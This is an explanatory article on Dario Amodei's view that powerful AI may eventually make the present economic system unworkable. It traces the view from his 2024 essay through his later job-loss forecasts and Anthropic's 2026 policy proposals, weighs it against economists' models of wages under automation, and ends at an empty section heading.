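# Dario Amodei's view that powerful AI may eventually require a new economic system

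## What Amodei argued in 2024

Dario Amodei is a co-founder and the chief executive of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay he published on his website in October 2024, he argued that people will stay economically useful for a while even after AI becomes better than they are at most work, but that this will not last. In the long run, he wrote, AI will be so capable and cheap that "our current economic setup will no longer make sense". The economic argument takes up four paragraphs near the end of the essay. Sherwood News' *Another AI manifesto just dropped* put the essay's length at 14,000 words.

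Most of the essay is about medicine, neuroscience, poverty and government. Amodei trained in biophysics and computational neuroscience, and he calls himself an informed amateur in development economics. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson was among those who read drafts. Amodei set out to describe how the world might look "if everything goes right", and he calls the results guesses. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #86*, read the essay as assuming that developers have solved the problem of controlling AI and that life otherwise stays fairly normal for some years. The economic passage depends on the same assumptions.

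Amodei dislikes the term "artificial general intelligence" and uses "powerful AI" instead. He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and can work by itself on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The computing resources used to train it can also run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, alone or together. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

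In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, but he set the timing aside and wrote about the five to ten years after its arrival. He repeated the definition almost word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) he wrote that another year or two of scaling would probably be enough to reach powerful AI. Two details of the definition matter for the economics. The number of copies is large but finite, so somebody has to choose what they work on. And AI can act on the physical world only through machines that somebody has to build.

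### Why people stay useful at first

The essay's last main section, "Work and meaning", opens with an imagined objector who grants that everything else has gone well, but asks how people will find meaning and survive economically when AI does everything. Amodei is fairly relaxed about meaning. He points out that most people are not the best in the world at anything, and that this doesn't seem to bother them much. He finds the economic problem harder. He describes it as the possibility that most or all people will be unable to contribute meaningfully to a sufficiently advanced AI-driven economy.

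For the short term, Amodei's answer is comparative advantage. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) had used this idea in March, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, to argue that most people could have well-paid work even if AI became better than humans at every conceivable task. Amodei says only that he agrees with arguments of this kind, without naming anyone who made them.

A producer has a comparative advantage in a task when it gives up less of other work to do that task than another producer would. What it gives up is its opportunity cost. Suppose that in an hour a person can write 1 report or make 2 home visits to patients, and that an AI with a robot can write 100 reports or make 20 visits. The AI has an absolute advantage in both tasks because it can do more of either in an hour. But the AI gives up 5 reports for each visit, while the person gives up only half a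 report, so the person has a comparative advantage in visits.

If the person spends an hour on visits instead of reports, they write one fewer report and make two more visits. The AI can then skip two visits, which saves it six minutes, enough time to write 10 reports. The patients get as many visits as before, and there are nine more reports. So whoever runs the AI does better to leave visits to the person, even though the AI is ten times as fast at them. How much the visits then pay is a separate question, on which economists disagree. The case for leaving visits to the person depends on the AI's hours being scarce, because an AI with spare hours could make visits without writing fewer reports.

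Amodei argues that if AI is better at just 90% of a job, "the other 10% will cause humans to become highly leveraged", raising their pay and creating new jobs that complement what AI is good at.

If a worker needs ten hours to write a report and AI does nine of those hours' work almost instantly, the worker can finish a report every hour, which is ten times the old output. In general, if AI takes over a share *s* of the work, output per worker rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), which is tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. At 100%, AI writes the reports without the worker, so the gain to the worker is largest just before it disappears. Even the tenfold figure is a best case, because it allows no time for checking the AI's work.

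Amodei's argument also depends on demand growing, a condition he leaves implicit. Suppose 100 people write 100 reports a day and could write 1,000 with AI. If cheaper reports lead customers to order 300, then 30 people can do the work and the other 70 have to find something else. Orders would have to rise tenfold to keep all 100 writing reports. Amodei simply asserts that the human 10% "expands to continue to employ almost everyone", whether in the old jobs or in new ones.

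History partly supports him here. Machines took over most farm work and later much factory work, and people crowded into the tasks that remained. As Smith notes, wages rose a great deal, though a simple supply-and-demand view would have predicted a fall. But those machines left plenty of work for people, so the past is a much weaker guide to an economy in which machines do all of it.

Amodei thinks the logic could still hold after AI becomes better at everything, because AI might remain inefficient or expensive at some tasks that it does well, or the "resource inputs" to people and AI might differ. He doesn't elaborate on the inputs, but he presumably means that AI runs on compute (chips and electricity) while people run on food and housing, so giving a task to a person frees compute for something else. He also expects people to keep a relative advantage, or even an absolute one, in the physical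 world "for a significant time". Daniel Susskind's *What will remain for people to do* adds two reasons that Amodei leaves out: customers may prefer a human for some tasks, and people may insist on human moral judgment in others.

Amodei's own conclusion is modest. The human economy may go on making sense "even a little past the point" at which powerful AI arrives.

### The long-run step

The next claim, which made the passage famous, takes up one sentence. Amodei thinks that in the long run AI will be "so broadly effective and so cheap" that the logic of comparative advantage will stop holding. He gives no estimate of what AI will cost, no threshold at which people stop being worth employing, and no economic model. By contrast, in his section on biology he lists past discoveries, asks what held them back, and argues from the answers that more intelligence would speed up the next ones.

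Taken strictly, the sentence is not quite right either. If the AI in the example became a hundred times faster at both tasks, it could write 10,000 reports or make 2,000 visits in an hour. A visit would still take it as long as 5 reports, so the person would still have the comparative advantage. Equal improvement at both tasks never changes that, but it does make the person's help worth less. An hour of the person's visits would save the AI under four seconds, instead of six minutes. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point about pay: people could keep a comparative advantage in a handful of leftover tasks at a fraction of today's wages.

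Amodei probably means either that AI becomes so plentiful that its hours are no longer scarce, or that people keep a comparative advantage that no longer earns them a living. It would be good to know which he means, because figures on chip and power supply would help assess the first claim, and figures on wages would help assess the second.

Amodei had already described the two stages before the essay, in a May 2024 interview that TIME published that June as *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on Being an Underdog*. He said that people and AI working together is "a great answer in the short run", but that in the long run society will have to think about how to organize the economy. His reason was that AI would be better than most people, maybe all, at most of what people do. By the reasoning of his own essay, that is not enough, because people would keep a comparative advantage even if AI were better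 at everything. His argument therefore also depends on AI being cheap, and he says almost nothing about that.

The closest the essay comes to a supporting argument is an earlier discussion of what limits intelligence. Experiments take time, data can be scarce, laws and habits slow progress, and physics sets limits. Amodei expects these to constrain even a very capable AI at first. Later, he thinks, intelligence "increasingly routes around" them, though they never fully disappear. He doesn't extend this to work by arguing that AI will gradually find ways around its need for people. If he did, he would also have to explain why the remaining constraints leave no paid role for humans.

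### What might come instead

Amodei admits that the prediction "might sound crazy", but points out that civilization has already moved from hunting and gathering to farming, then to feudalism and then to industrialism. He suggests that hunter-gatherers might not have understood what useful function people could serve in a mechanized society. This history is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the present economic system is permanent, but it is less reassuring as a precedent, because most people in each of those economies still lived by their work.

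Amodei suspects that "some new and stranger thing" will be necessary and that nobody has yet envisioned it well. He briefly raises four possibilities.

The simplest option Amodei raises is a large universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. He suspects it will be "only a small part of a solution". He doesn't say why in the essay, but he had told TIME that a basic income was better than nothing, though it would be "kind of dystopian" for a few people to make trillions and for the government to hand the money out. He said he would much prefer a world in which everyone can contribute.

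The strangest possibility he raises is a capitalist economy of AI systems. These systems would produce an enormous amount and pass resources on to people through a secondary economy, based on what the AI systems judge worth rewarding in humans. That judgment would ultimately derive from human values. This idea is hard to reconcile with what Amodei writes two sections earlier, where he doubts that AI could solve the "socialist calculation problem" (whether a central planner can allocate resources as well as a market does) and says governments should not turn their economic policy over to an AI even if it could. He might reply that many AI systems trading with one another are not a central planner. That would answer the technical doubt but not the worry about handing over control, since AI systems would still be deciding what each person gets.

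Amodei also suggests, in one short sentence, that the economy might run on "Whuffie points". Whuffie is the currency in Cory Doctorow's novel *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*, where how much people have depends on how well others think of them. Finally, he allows that the prediction could be wrong, and that people might turn out to be economically valuable after all in some way that the usual economic models miss.

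Amodei writes that all of these ideas have "tons of possible problems" and that only a lot of experimentation would show whether they make sense. He adds that exploitative or dystopian outcomes are possible, and that people will probably have to fight to prevent them. He says the section is short because he lacks clear answers, and that he hopes to write more later.

### Common misreadings

Amodei gave no date for the change. He said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, but he placed the end of the present economic setup some way after its arrival, at an unspecified point in "the long run". Readers have often read more into the passage than this, and it is easy to combine the two statements into a forecast of economic upheaval in 2026.

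Amodei did not say that capitalism is ending now. He expected the near future to be good for workers, and one of his four candidates for a later economic system is a form of capitalism.

He did not endorse a replacement, either. In 2024 he only mentioned universal basic income (UBI), with evident reservations. Traders Union's *AI sector leaders back universal basic income as automation risk grows* counts him among UBI's backers based on the 2024 essay, though it correctly reports that he saw UBI as one element of a broader response. Slashdot's *Tech CEOs Call for a Universal Basic Income* quotes a Washington Post article in which his line about the "current economic setup" appears, without its date, right after a statement that he has called for relief measures potentially including UBI. He did move in that direction later, naming UBI in June 2026 among the possible mechanisms if AI lowers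 the demand for labor more permanently (Fortune, 2026).

Amodei also treats the economic problem as separate from the problems of meaning and inequality, though people tend to treat them as one. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, so a person could lose all economic value and still have a meaningful life. The essay has a real gap on inequality. In the section on poverty, he writes that inequality of wealth seems harder than unequal access to new technology, and that he will discuss it under "Work and meaning". Under "Work and meaning", he writes that he has already discussed inequality in the section on poverty. As a result, he never discusses who will own the AI systems and the income from them. He had, however, told TIME that year that wealth might be growing too concentrated for a healthy democracy, and he compared the risk to the Gilded Age, when industrialists "essentially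 took over government".

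## How Amodei has developed the argument since

Amodei still holds the two-stage view he set out in 2024, but he has become much gloomier about the first stage. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he expected AI to make most workers more productive for some time before the current economic system stopped working. In May 2025 he began warning that serious unemployment could come within a few years, and in January 2026 he explained at length why he thinks AI differs from earlier machines, a subject the 2024 essay barely covered.

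### The entry-level jobs forecast

In a 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Companies at the time used AI mostly to help their employees, but he expected them to shift towards having it do the employees' jobs, perhaps in as little as two years. He imagined one scenario in which cancer is cured and the economy grows 10% a year, while a fifth of people have no job.

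This forecast could easily come true without the long-run claim that the economic setup will stop making sense, and vice versa, though people often conflate the two. The forecast has a deadline and is mainly about people starting out in office jobs. It depends on whether employers cut jobs faster than people can find other work. The long-run claim has no date, covers nearly everyone, and depends on whether human work will be worth paying for at all. Unemployment could hit 15% in 2028 and fall back by 2035 as people settle into new jobs, which would make the forecast right but bring the long-run claim no closer to coming true. Or companies could adopt AI so slowly that nothing dramatic happens by 2030, and people could still become uneconomic to employ decades later.

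The forecast of 20% unemployment a few years on conflicts with the optimistic half of the 2024 essay, in which almost everyone stays employed at first.

The wording of Amodei's job-loss forecast has also changed. Axios reported it as "wipe out", but *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) says "displace" and, a few paragraphs later, uses the vaguer phrase "being disrupted". Axios printed no calculation behind the unemployment figure, and Amodei left the figure out when he restated the forecast. He thinks powerful AI may be only one or two years away, but he allows up to five years for the job losses because companies take time to adopt new technology. He also agreed that AI was probably not displacing workers yet.

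Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, expects a smaller rise in unemployment from AI than Amodei does. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, reports McCrory's finding that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, which stood at 4.2% in June 2026. McCrory saw softer hiring of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, but he doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by mid-2027. If he is right, Amodei's forecast will look less likely, but its five-year period doesn't end until May 2030.

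### Why AI might not be like the tractor

Some critics of the forecast accused Amodei of the "lump of labor" fallacy, the assumption that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that every job a machine takes is one fewer for people. He replied in January by accepting the usual account and saying where he expects it to fail.

Amodei uses farming to illustrate how automation has affected work. Better plows made farmers more productive and raised their wages. Threshing machines then took over whole parts of the job, but even when machines did 90% of it, farmers could do ten times as much of the rest. Finally machines did nearly everything, and people left for factories and later for offices. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, compared with a low single-digit percentage now. Amodei accepts this history and agrees that the amount of work in an economy isn't fixed, but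 he gives four reasons why he would "bet pretty strongly against" AI following the same course.

One factor is the speed of AI progress. Amodei writes that in about two years, AI models went from barely completing a line of code to writing all or nearly all of the code for some engineers, including some at Anthropic. Workers and labor markets adjust much more slowly. He concedes that speed alone makes the transition more painful but doesn't stop employment from recovering.

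He also points to the breadth of what AI can do. Displaced farmers could move to factory work, which was new but fairly similar. A graduate who can't get into finance might try consulting or law, but those jobs need similar general abilities, so AI could close off all of them at once. It would also be good at whatever new jobs automation creates. This is why he calls AI a "general labor substitute for humans".

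His third worry is that AI is matching people of lower ability first and then moving up. In coding it went from mediocre to strong to very strong, and he thinks other office work is following. Someone with an outdated skill can retrain, but raising a person's general ability is much harder, so Amodei fears an "underclass" of people with no work or very low pay. This seems the weakest of the four reasons. Most of his evidence comes from coding, and the argument doesn't fit the entry-level forecast very well, because a first-year associate at a law firm lacks experience, not ability.

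Finally, AI developers can fix the gaps in AI's abilities that would otherwise leave work for people. If a machine makes widgets but someone has to load it, and loading takes 1% of the old effort, the same workers can make a hundred times as many widgets. But AI developers test each model for weaknesses, collect tasks that expose them, and train the next model on those tasks. Amodei's example is image generators that drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, a flaw many people thought was permanent.

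This is the most important addition to the 2024 argument, because Amodei had based his short-run optimism on the 10% of a job that AI can't do, and he is now describing how that 10% might disappear. McCrory's evidence so far points the other way. He calls AI's abilities "stubbornly jagged" and, Lichtenberg reports, found no occupation in the US Labor Department's classification for which Claude handles every task. But this finding covers only one point in time, so it can't show how fast the gaps are closing, which is what Amodei's claim is about. Counting the leftover tasks again with each new model would help show who is right.

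Amodei's points about the breadth of AI's abilities and the repair of its weaknesses together make a decent case that AI could eventually do every job, but they don't show that nobody would pay people to work. That depends on comparative advantage, on which Amodei adds only a short objection about trading costs and very low wages.

He has changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, about physical work. In 2024 he expected people to keep an advantage in the physical world for a significant time. In January he doubted that this advantage would last long, because powerful AI would speed up the development of robots and then control them. He is less sure about jobs that call for a human touch. His main evidence is an anecdote about his sister, who found during a difficult pregnancy that Claude had a better bedside manner than the people treating her.

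### Losing leverage, and buying time

The 2024 essay did not discuss who would own the AI systems. This has since become one of Amodei's main concerns, and he ties it to democracy. He told Axios that democracy depends on the average person "having leverage through creating economic value". In January he added that governments have to pay attention to ordinary people partly because the economy can't run without them. If it can, he argued, a small and very rich group could end up controlling policy.

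A government can replace lost wages with a monthly payment, but people living on the payment still can't go on strike. If Amodei is right about leverage, they would have to trust whoever controls the money to keep sending it. He doesn't draw this conclusion himself, but it matters for everything he proposes.

He supports the worry with rough numbers. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of US GDP in his day, which would be $600 billion now, and Amodei puts Elon Musk's at about $700 billion already. He imagines AI firms with revenue of $3 trillion a year. The total value of labor is about $60 trillion a year, so a company that supplied a quarter of it at a fifth of the human price would earn $60 trillion × 0.25 × 0.2 = $3 trillion. He thinks that at a valuation of $30 trillion, some people would each own trillions of dollars.

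Amodei's main remedy is progressive taxation, either general or aimed at AI companies. He tells billionaires that if they don't support a good version, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". In 2025 he had suggested a "token tax" that would give the government perhaps 3% of the revenue AI companies earn from the use of their models. Axios suggested it could raise trillions. A 3% tax on $3 trillion of annual revenue would raise $90 billion a year, so raising trillions would take either a vastly larger industry or several decades.

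Amodei also wants companies to use AI to do more with the same staff instead of cutting jobs. He adds that in a rich enough world, companies might keep paying employees long after those employees stop producing economic value.

Amodei thinks all of these measures only postpone the problem. He expects that AI will eventually be capable of every task, and he hopes that by then it can help people restructure markets so that they work for everyone. He made the same long-run claim in 2024, but more tentatively. He still doesn't describe the new system, and his suggestions no longer include the universal basic income and AI-run economy he floated in 2024.

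### Did he reverse himself in May 2026?

On May 5, 2026, Amodei invoked the Jevons paradox on stage with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, at an Anthropic event for the financial industry. William Stanley Jevons, a 19th-century economist, noticed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal in total, because efficiency made coal cheaper to use. By the same logic, if AI makes lawyers ten times as productive, legal services get cheaper and people may buy so much more of them that lawyers stay busy. Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, the other 10% expands to fill everyone's time.

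The press took this as a change of heart. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, wrote that Amodei was "changing the narrative". Three weeks later Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, went further and said both men had admitted they were wrong. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did say he had been "pretty wrong", but Amodei made no such admission in the remarks Rogelberg quotes. Rogelberg also gives Amodei's original forecast as half of all white-collar jobs, leaving out "entry-level", which makes the supposed retreat look bigger.

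Amodei's remarks at the May event were consistent with his earlier views. The 90% argument is in the 2024 essay, and he had named the Jevons paradox in his farming story in January, with the same numbers. At the event, he warned almost at once that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could put the economy under unusual strain. A few days before, in an interview that a Fortune photo caption dates to April 30, he had repeated the entry-level forecast to Emily Chang and given the 90% argument within seconds of it. The interview appears in Bloomberg's profile *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), which came out on June 10. Asked whether he stood by the forecast, he said he was "still the same order of concern", according to telecomlive.in's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, who keeps warning AI will wipe millions of*.

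Amodei's emphasis changed between January and May, perhaps partly because of the setting. In January he used the paradox to describe a stage that farming had passed through, and he doubted that such a stage would protect workers this time. In May he led with the paradox in front of the banks his company sells to. Lichtenberg suggests that a more hopeful tone may simply have become useful to Anthropic, and nothing in the record rules that out.

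Amodei also hasn't reconciled the hopeful story with the gloomy forecast, though both cover the same few years. Perhaps they apply to different people. If AI takes over junior lawyers' document review, the remaining 10% may be judgment and client work, which partners already do. Partners would then become more productive while firms hired fewer beginners. Lichtenberg makes a similar point about law firms.

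Even the partners, like the report writers in the earlier example, would need demand to rise tenfold just to keep them all in work. Demand would have to rise further for a true Jevons effect, in which firms employ more partners than before.

### The June 2026 proposals

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that June, Amodei wrote that there is a "decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss whatever companies and governments do. He added that this might be an intrinsic property of the technology, because AI replicates human thinking so broadly. He gave a different reason in a footnote, where he wrote that the pace of AI may overwhelm the Jevons paradox and comparative advantage. This second reason is less convincing than the first, since he had conceded in January that speed alone implies a painful transition rather than a permanent loss.

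He says policy should first try to slow job losses. Wage insurance would pay people part or all of the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job, and tax incentives would reward employers for keeping staff. If AI permanently lowers the demand for labor, he thinks a significant fraction of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. This could be a UBI, funded by taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains, or universal capital accounts, which give every citizen some investments. WGAU's *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (2026) also presented UBI as conditional, using the phrase "might be necessary" in its page title.

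Anthropic released a longer set of proposals alongside the essay. In its Economic Policy Framework, Anthropic (2026) distinguishes a temporary shock from a lasting fall in the demand for labor, and sorts its recommendations for the US into three tiers by unemployment rate.

Tier 1 is for an economy where unemployment looks normal, at about 5%, but people are changing jobs a lot. The main measure is universal capital accounts. The federal government already seeds accounts for children at birth, and Anthropic would extend them to young adults and workers in exposed occupations, and eventually to every adult of working age. It would also let the accounts hold shares in AI companies, which would presumably benefit Anthropic too. The tier also includes wage insurance, retention tax credits, training grants and looser occupational licensing. Anthropic acknowledges that the evidence for wage insurance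 is mixed. It seems to have worked in the US, but results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

The accounts would grow too slowly for Amodei's own timetable. At 7% a year, $1,000 becomes only about $1,400 in five years. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts won't cushion job losses that come soon, and says this is why they have to start early.

In Tier 2, when unemployment reaches about 10%, the priority is unemployment insurance that lasts longer and starts automatically. People who had used up their benefits would get monthly payments for basic needs, with more for those who take jobs in fields short of workers, such as healthcare and child care. Anthropic would also support regulations and incentives to manage the pace at which firms displace workers. It insists that these apply to every firm, since one that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others. This is a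 striking offer from an AI company, though it would take effect only once unemployment was already very high.

Tier 3 begins when unemployment exceeds "historical peaks", which Anthropic doesn't specify. US unemployment reached nearly 15% in April 2020 and roughly 25% in the Great Depression. Even the worst case in Amodei's 2025 forecast would fall short of Tier 3 if the Depression is the benchmark.

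The unemployment rate could also fail to show the problem. If people keep a comparative advantage in work that pays almost nothing, many of them will still count as employed. Anthropic says governments should also watch wages and labor's share of national income, but it sets no thresholds for them.

For Tier 3, Anthropic suggests extending unemployment benefits further and moving them towards a common floor, because paying people according to an old salary gets harder to defend over time. It also suggests spending more public money on work with people and communities. It says new revenue might come from capital gains, consumption or AI use, and governments might share it through UBI, a sovereign wealth fund or part-ownership of AI companies. But the company writes, "We are not yet ready to advocate specific policies for this scenario."

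Anthropic's policy proposals are most detailed for economies where Amodei's long-run claim hasn't come true, and less detailed for Tier 3, the scenario in which the current economic setup stops making sense. Anthropic says it designed them for AI that already exists or will arrive within about a year, and it expects that a society where most income no longer comes from work would need help from more capable AI. The company has put $200 million into a fund for research on such policies and another $150 million into a fellowship program for people early in their careers.

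### Since June

In November 2026 a story spread from a Wall Street Journal profile that Amodei wanted to use immersive video games to calm people who had lost their jobs to AI. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Amodei Once Suggested Immersive Video Games Could Calm AI Job-Loss Unrest*, explains that Amodei raised the idea with colleagues at OpenAI, which he left in 2020, and that it was never an Anthropic plan. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CEO on AI job losses* (2026) described him as "openly discussing" it now. Wilkins (2026), in *Dario Amodei Suggested That Hyper-Addictive Video Games Could Be Used to Stave*, got the dates right and said it was uncertain whether Amodei still believes it, but called him one of the chief proponents of UBI, which overstates what he wrote in June.

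In his most recent remarks, reported in EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (December 2026), Amodei said that the risk to jobs may limit how fast the US can deploy AI, and that the American industry should not pause on its own. In June, Anthropic had applied the same reasoning to a pause by a single firm, and in January Amodei had applied it to countries, writing that authoritarian states would keep going if the democracies stopped.

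## Would human labor still pay? Economists on both sides

Comparative advantage guarantees that people will have something useful to do, but the work may not pay enough to live on. Whether Amodei is right that the present economic setup will stop making sense depends largely on what that work would pay, and economists' models differ widely on this.

Few of those economists were responding to Amodei. Tyler Cowen did respond, in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), published the same month as Amodei's 2024 essay. He agreed with much of the essay but expected slower progress because he thought human imperfections and legal and institutional constraints were more binding than Amodei did. He didn't discuss comparative advantage or the possible need for a new economic system. Two later papers come closer to addressing Amodei's argument. Pascual Restrepo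 (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, and Luis Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, both borrow his phrase "country of geniuses" and ask what people would do in an economy that had one. Restrepo, a Yale economist, has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

### What an hour of work would be worth

In the earlier example, the AI can write 100 reports or make 20 home visits in an hour, and the person can write 1 report or make 2 visits. If a report sells for $1, an hour of the AI's time is worth $100. A visit takes the AI three minutes, so it costs $5. Nobody will pay a person more than that for the same visit, so the person can earn at most $10 an hour.

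People may well earn less. As long as patients want more visits than people can make, AI has to make the rest, and the price stays at $5. If there are enough people to make every visit, they compete with one another and the price can drop to 50 cents, where they would do just as well writing one report an hour for $1. So the hourly wage lies between $1 and $10.

Now suppose compute becomes so abundant that an AI hour costs $1 instead of $100. A visit by AI then costs 5 cents, and the most the person can earn falls from $10 an hour to 10 cents. Reports are also a hundred times cheaper, so an hour's pay still buys 10 of them. But if land and energy prices stay the same, it buys only a hundredth as much of them as before. The person can still afford as much of what AI makes, but could easily be unable to pay the rent.

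In general, an hour's wage can't exceed the AI time that the person's work saves, multiplied by the price of that time. Here an hour of visits saves six minutes of AI time. Economists disagree mostly about the price.

### Compute with better things to do

Smith thinks the price could stay high. In his example, some amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for an hour, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same compute could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer. Using it as a doctor would give up $1,000, so the human doctor sees the patient.

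Readers told Smith that he didn't understand how cheap compute would get. He replied that more AI makes society richer, and that people spend the extra money, which bids up the price of AI's best uses. On this view, the opportunity cost of AI keeps rising no matter how much AI there is.

Smith's conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the price of compute depends on the least valuable job still worth giving it, not the most valuable. If there is enough compute to do all the engineering anyone wants, the rest goes to medicine, and then to haircuts. He is right only if a richer society keeps finding new high-value uses for AI as fast as it builds chips.

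When Smith reposted the piece in 2026, he stressed that he had claimed only that well-paid work was possible. He wrote that it depends on limits that apply to AI but not to people, such as a shortage of compute or restrictions on the energy and land that data centers can use. He now presents the post as an argument for some restriction of that kind, which makes his position much closer to Amodei's than his title suggests.

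Garicano is more precise about when compute would stop being scarce. He treats work as a stock of problems. Suppose a solved problem is worth $100 and AI solves 80% of the problems it attempts, so each attempt is worth $80 on average. Someone first has to turn a messy need into a task that AI can attempt, by specifying the job, supplying the data and arranging to verify the result. If that costs $30, firms keep creating tasks until they run short of compute. Compute then earns $50 a task, and people earn something because their work saves compute. If preparing a task costs $80 or more, firms stop creating them. Compute sits idle, its price falls to zero, and everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job.

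Garicano argues that people will be replaced as horses were only if three things are true at once: AI can work without a person, there is more compute than problems to use it on, and new problems cost too much to create. If AI still needs a human for part of each task, all the income goes to labor even when compute is free. His example is radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 AI was beating radiologists on some benchmarks. Yet demand for radiologists and their wages are at record highs, because legal liability and the variety of real cases keep a person involved.

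Radiology is good evidence about AI that can't work alone, but Amodei defines powerful AI as able to work alone. Garicano describes the people who would lose out as low-skilled, meaning that they know less than the AI. If AI is as capable as Amodei expects, that includes nearly everyone. Garicano's model shows only that wages stay above zero when compute is scarce, which would be true even if they fell to ten cents an hour.

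### How wages could rise and then collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Korinek and Suh model the path from today's economy to full automation. They presented the work at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, among other places, before publishing it. They divide human work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing each one takes. In their model, machines take over the tasks that need the least computing first, then those that need more.

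The economy needs some of every task, so at first automation makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, and wages rise. Amodei makes this argument about the last 10% of a job. But as automation spreads, people crowd into fewer tasks. Once the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labor, people are no longer scarce, so they do the same tasks as machines and earn the same return.

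With ten times as much capital as labor, this happens when machines do 10/11 of all tasks, or about 91%. In Korinek and Suh's illustration, wages rise steeply until machines do about 80% of tasks, then soon fall by about 85%. This is a problem for Amodei's near-term optimism, because wages can collapse while people alone still do nearly a tenth of all tasks.

Building more machines pushes the threshold up, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, which is plausible because the brain is finite, machines eventually do them all and wages collapse no matter how much people save and invest. If there is no limit, wages can rise forever, as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks more slowly than capital grows. With the values Korinek and Suh chose to illustrate their model, capital can grow by 18% a year in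 the long run, though this isn't a forecast. In their business-as-usual scenario, the human share shrinks by only 1% a year and wages grow by about 2%.

With the paper's starting values, the wage falls to a little over a third of its initial level and stays there while the economy grows by 18% a year. Smith takes some comfort in the fact that people never become worthless. He also points out that the result is good or bad depending on an edge case, namely whether a few tasks remain that only humans can do.

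In another scenario, AI automates a large share of tasks within a few years but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse at first, then start to grow by about the ninth year, once investment has caught up and workers are scarce again. Wage figures alone would make Amodei's long-run claim look correct for most of a decade before it proved wrong.

### Earning what the compute would cost

Restrepo assumes that AI can do any task given enough compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. His model separates work the economy needs in order to keep growing, which he calls "bottleneck" work, from "supplementary" work. Bottleneck work includes producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science, while supplementary work may include the arts, hospitality and academic economics. In the model, AI eventually does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, but it may leave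 some supplementary work entirely to people.

He addresses the argument from comparative advantage. If the country of geniuses specialized in reports and people specialized in visits, reports would grow in number every year while visits stayed fixed. An economy that needs both would soon be badly unbalanced, so AI has to make visits as well. This is consistent with comparative advantage because, as Restrepo notes, even in the textbook theory a country that is large enough produces both goods and sets their relative price.

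People then earn the value of the compute that would replace them, which is the $10 ceiling in the example. Where only people still do supplementary work, they earn less than their ceiling, because otherwise it would be profitable to have AI do the work. Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo expects AI never to take over most human work. He is more cautious in the paper, where he calls this an "intriguing possibility", and a job that is safe because it pays too little to automate is of limited benefit to the worker.

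As compute grows, labor's share of national income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo estimates that the world's computers can now perform about 10²¹ operations a second and might one day reach 10⁵⁴. He puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By those figures, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all the world's computers, so compute would have to double more than 16 times to match them. This is only a rough guide to timing, because AI may need far less computing than a brain to do the same job.

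Restrepo argues that workers as a group would not end up poorer, even with a shrinking share of income. A representative group of workers who moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way would earn what they used to. If that were more than they were adding to the AI economy, moving them would raise total output, and a competitive economy would already have moved them. So total wages must be at least as high as before AI.

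This is less reassuring than it sounds, because "before" means an economy with no compute at all. People today already earn more because they work with machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages under full automation exactly equal wages with no automation, which would be a collapse from today's level. The two papers therefore agree much more than their conclusions suggest.

Restrepo finds that wages also depend on whether compute or algorithms limit automation. If compute is the limit, total wages rise steadily, though wages in individual trades can fall for a time. If compute is plentiful but the algorithms to use it are still missing, wages can fall suddenly, and workers always take a pay cut when AI learns the last task in their trade. Amodei describes developers finding a model's weaknesses and training them away, which sounds more like the second case.

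AI could also speed up science. In Restrepo's extension of the model, better technology makes every unit of compute more productive, which raises the wage ceiling. This gives Smith's claim about rising opportunity costs a firmer basis than the one he offers. On Empiricrafting, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed whether real wages would be higher a century after such AI arrives than they are today. Benzell put the chance at 70% before considering the paper and 71% afterwards. Fradkin was agnostic because he thinks the answer depends on the transition.

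### Could tiny transaction costs end the trade?

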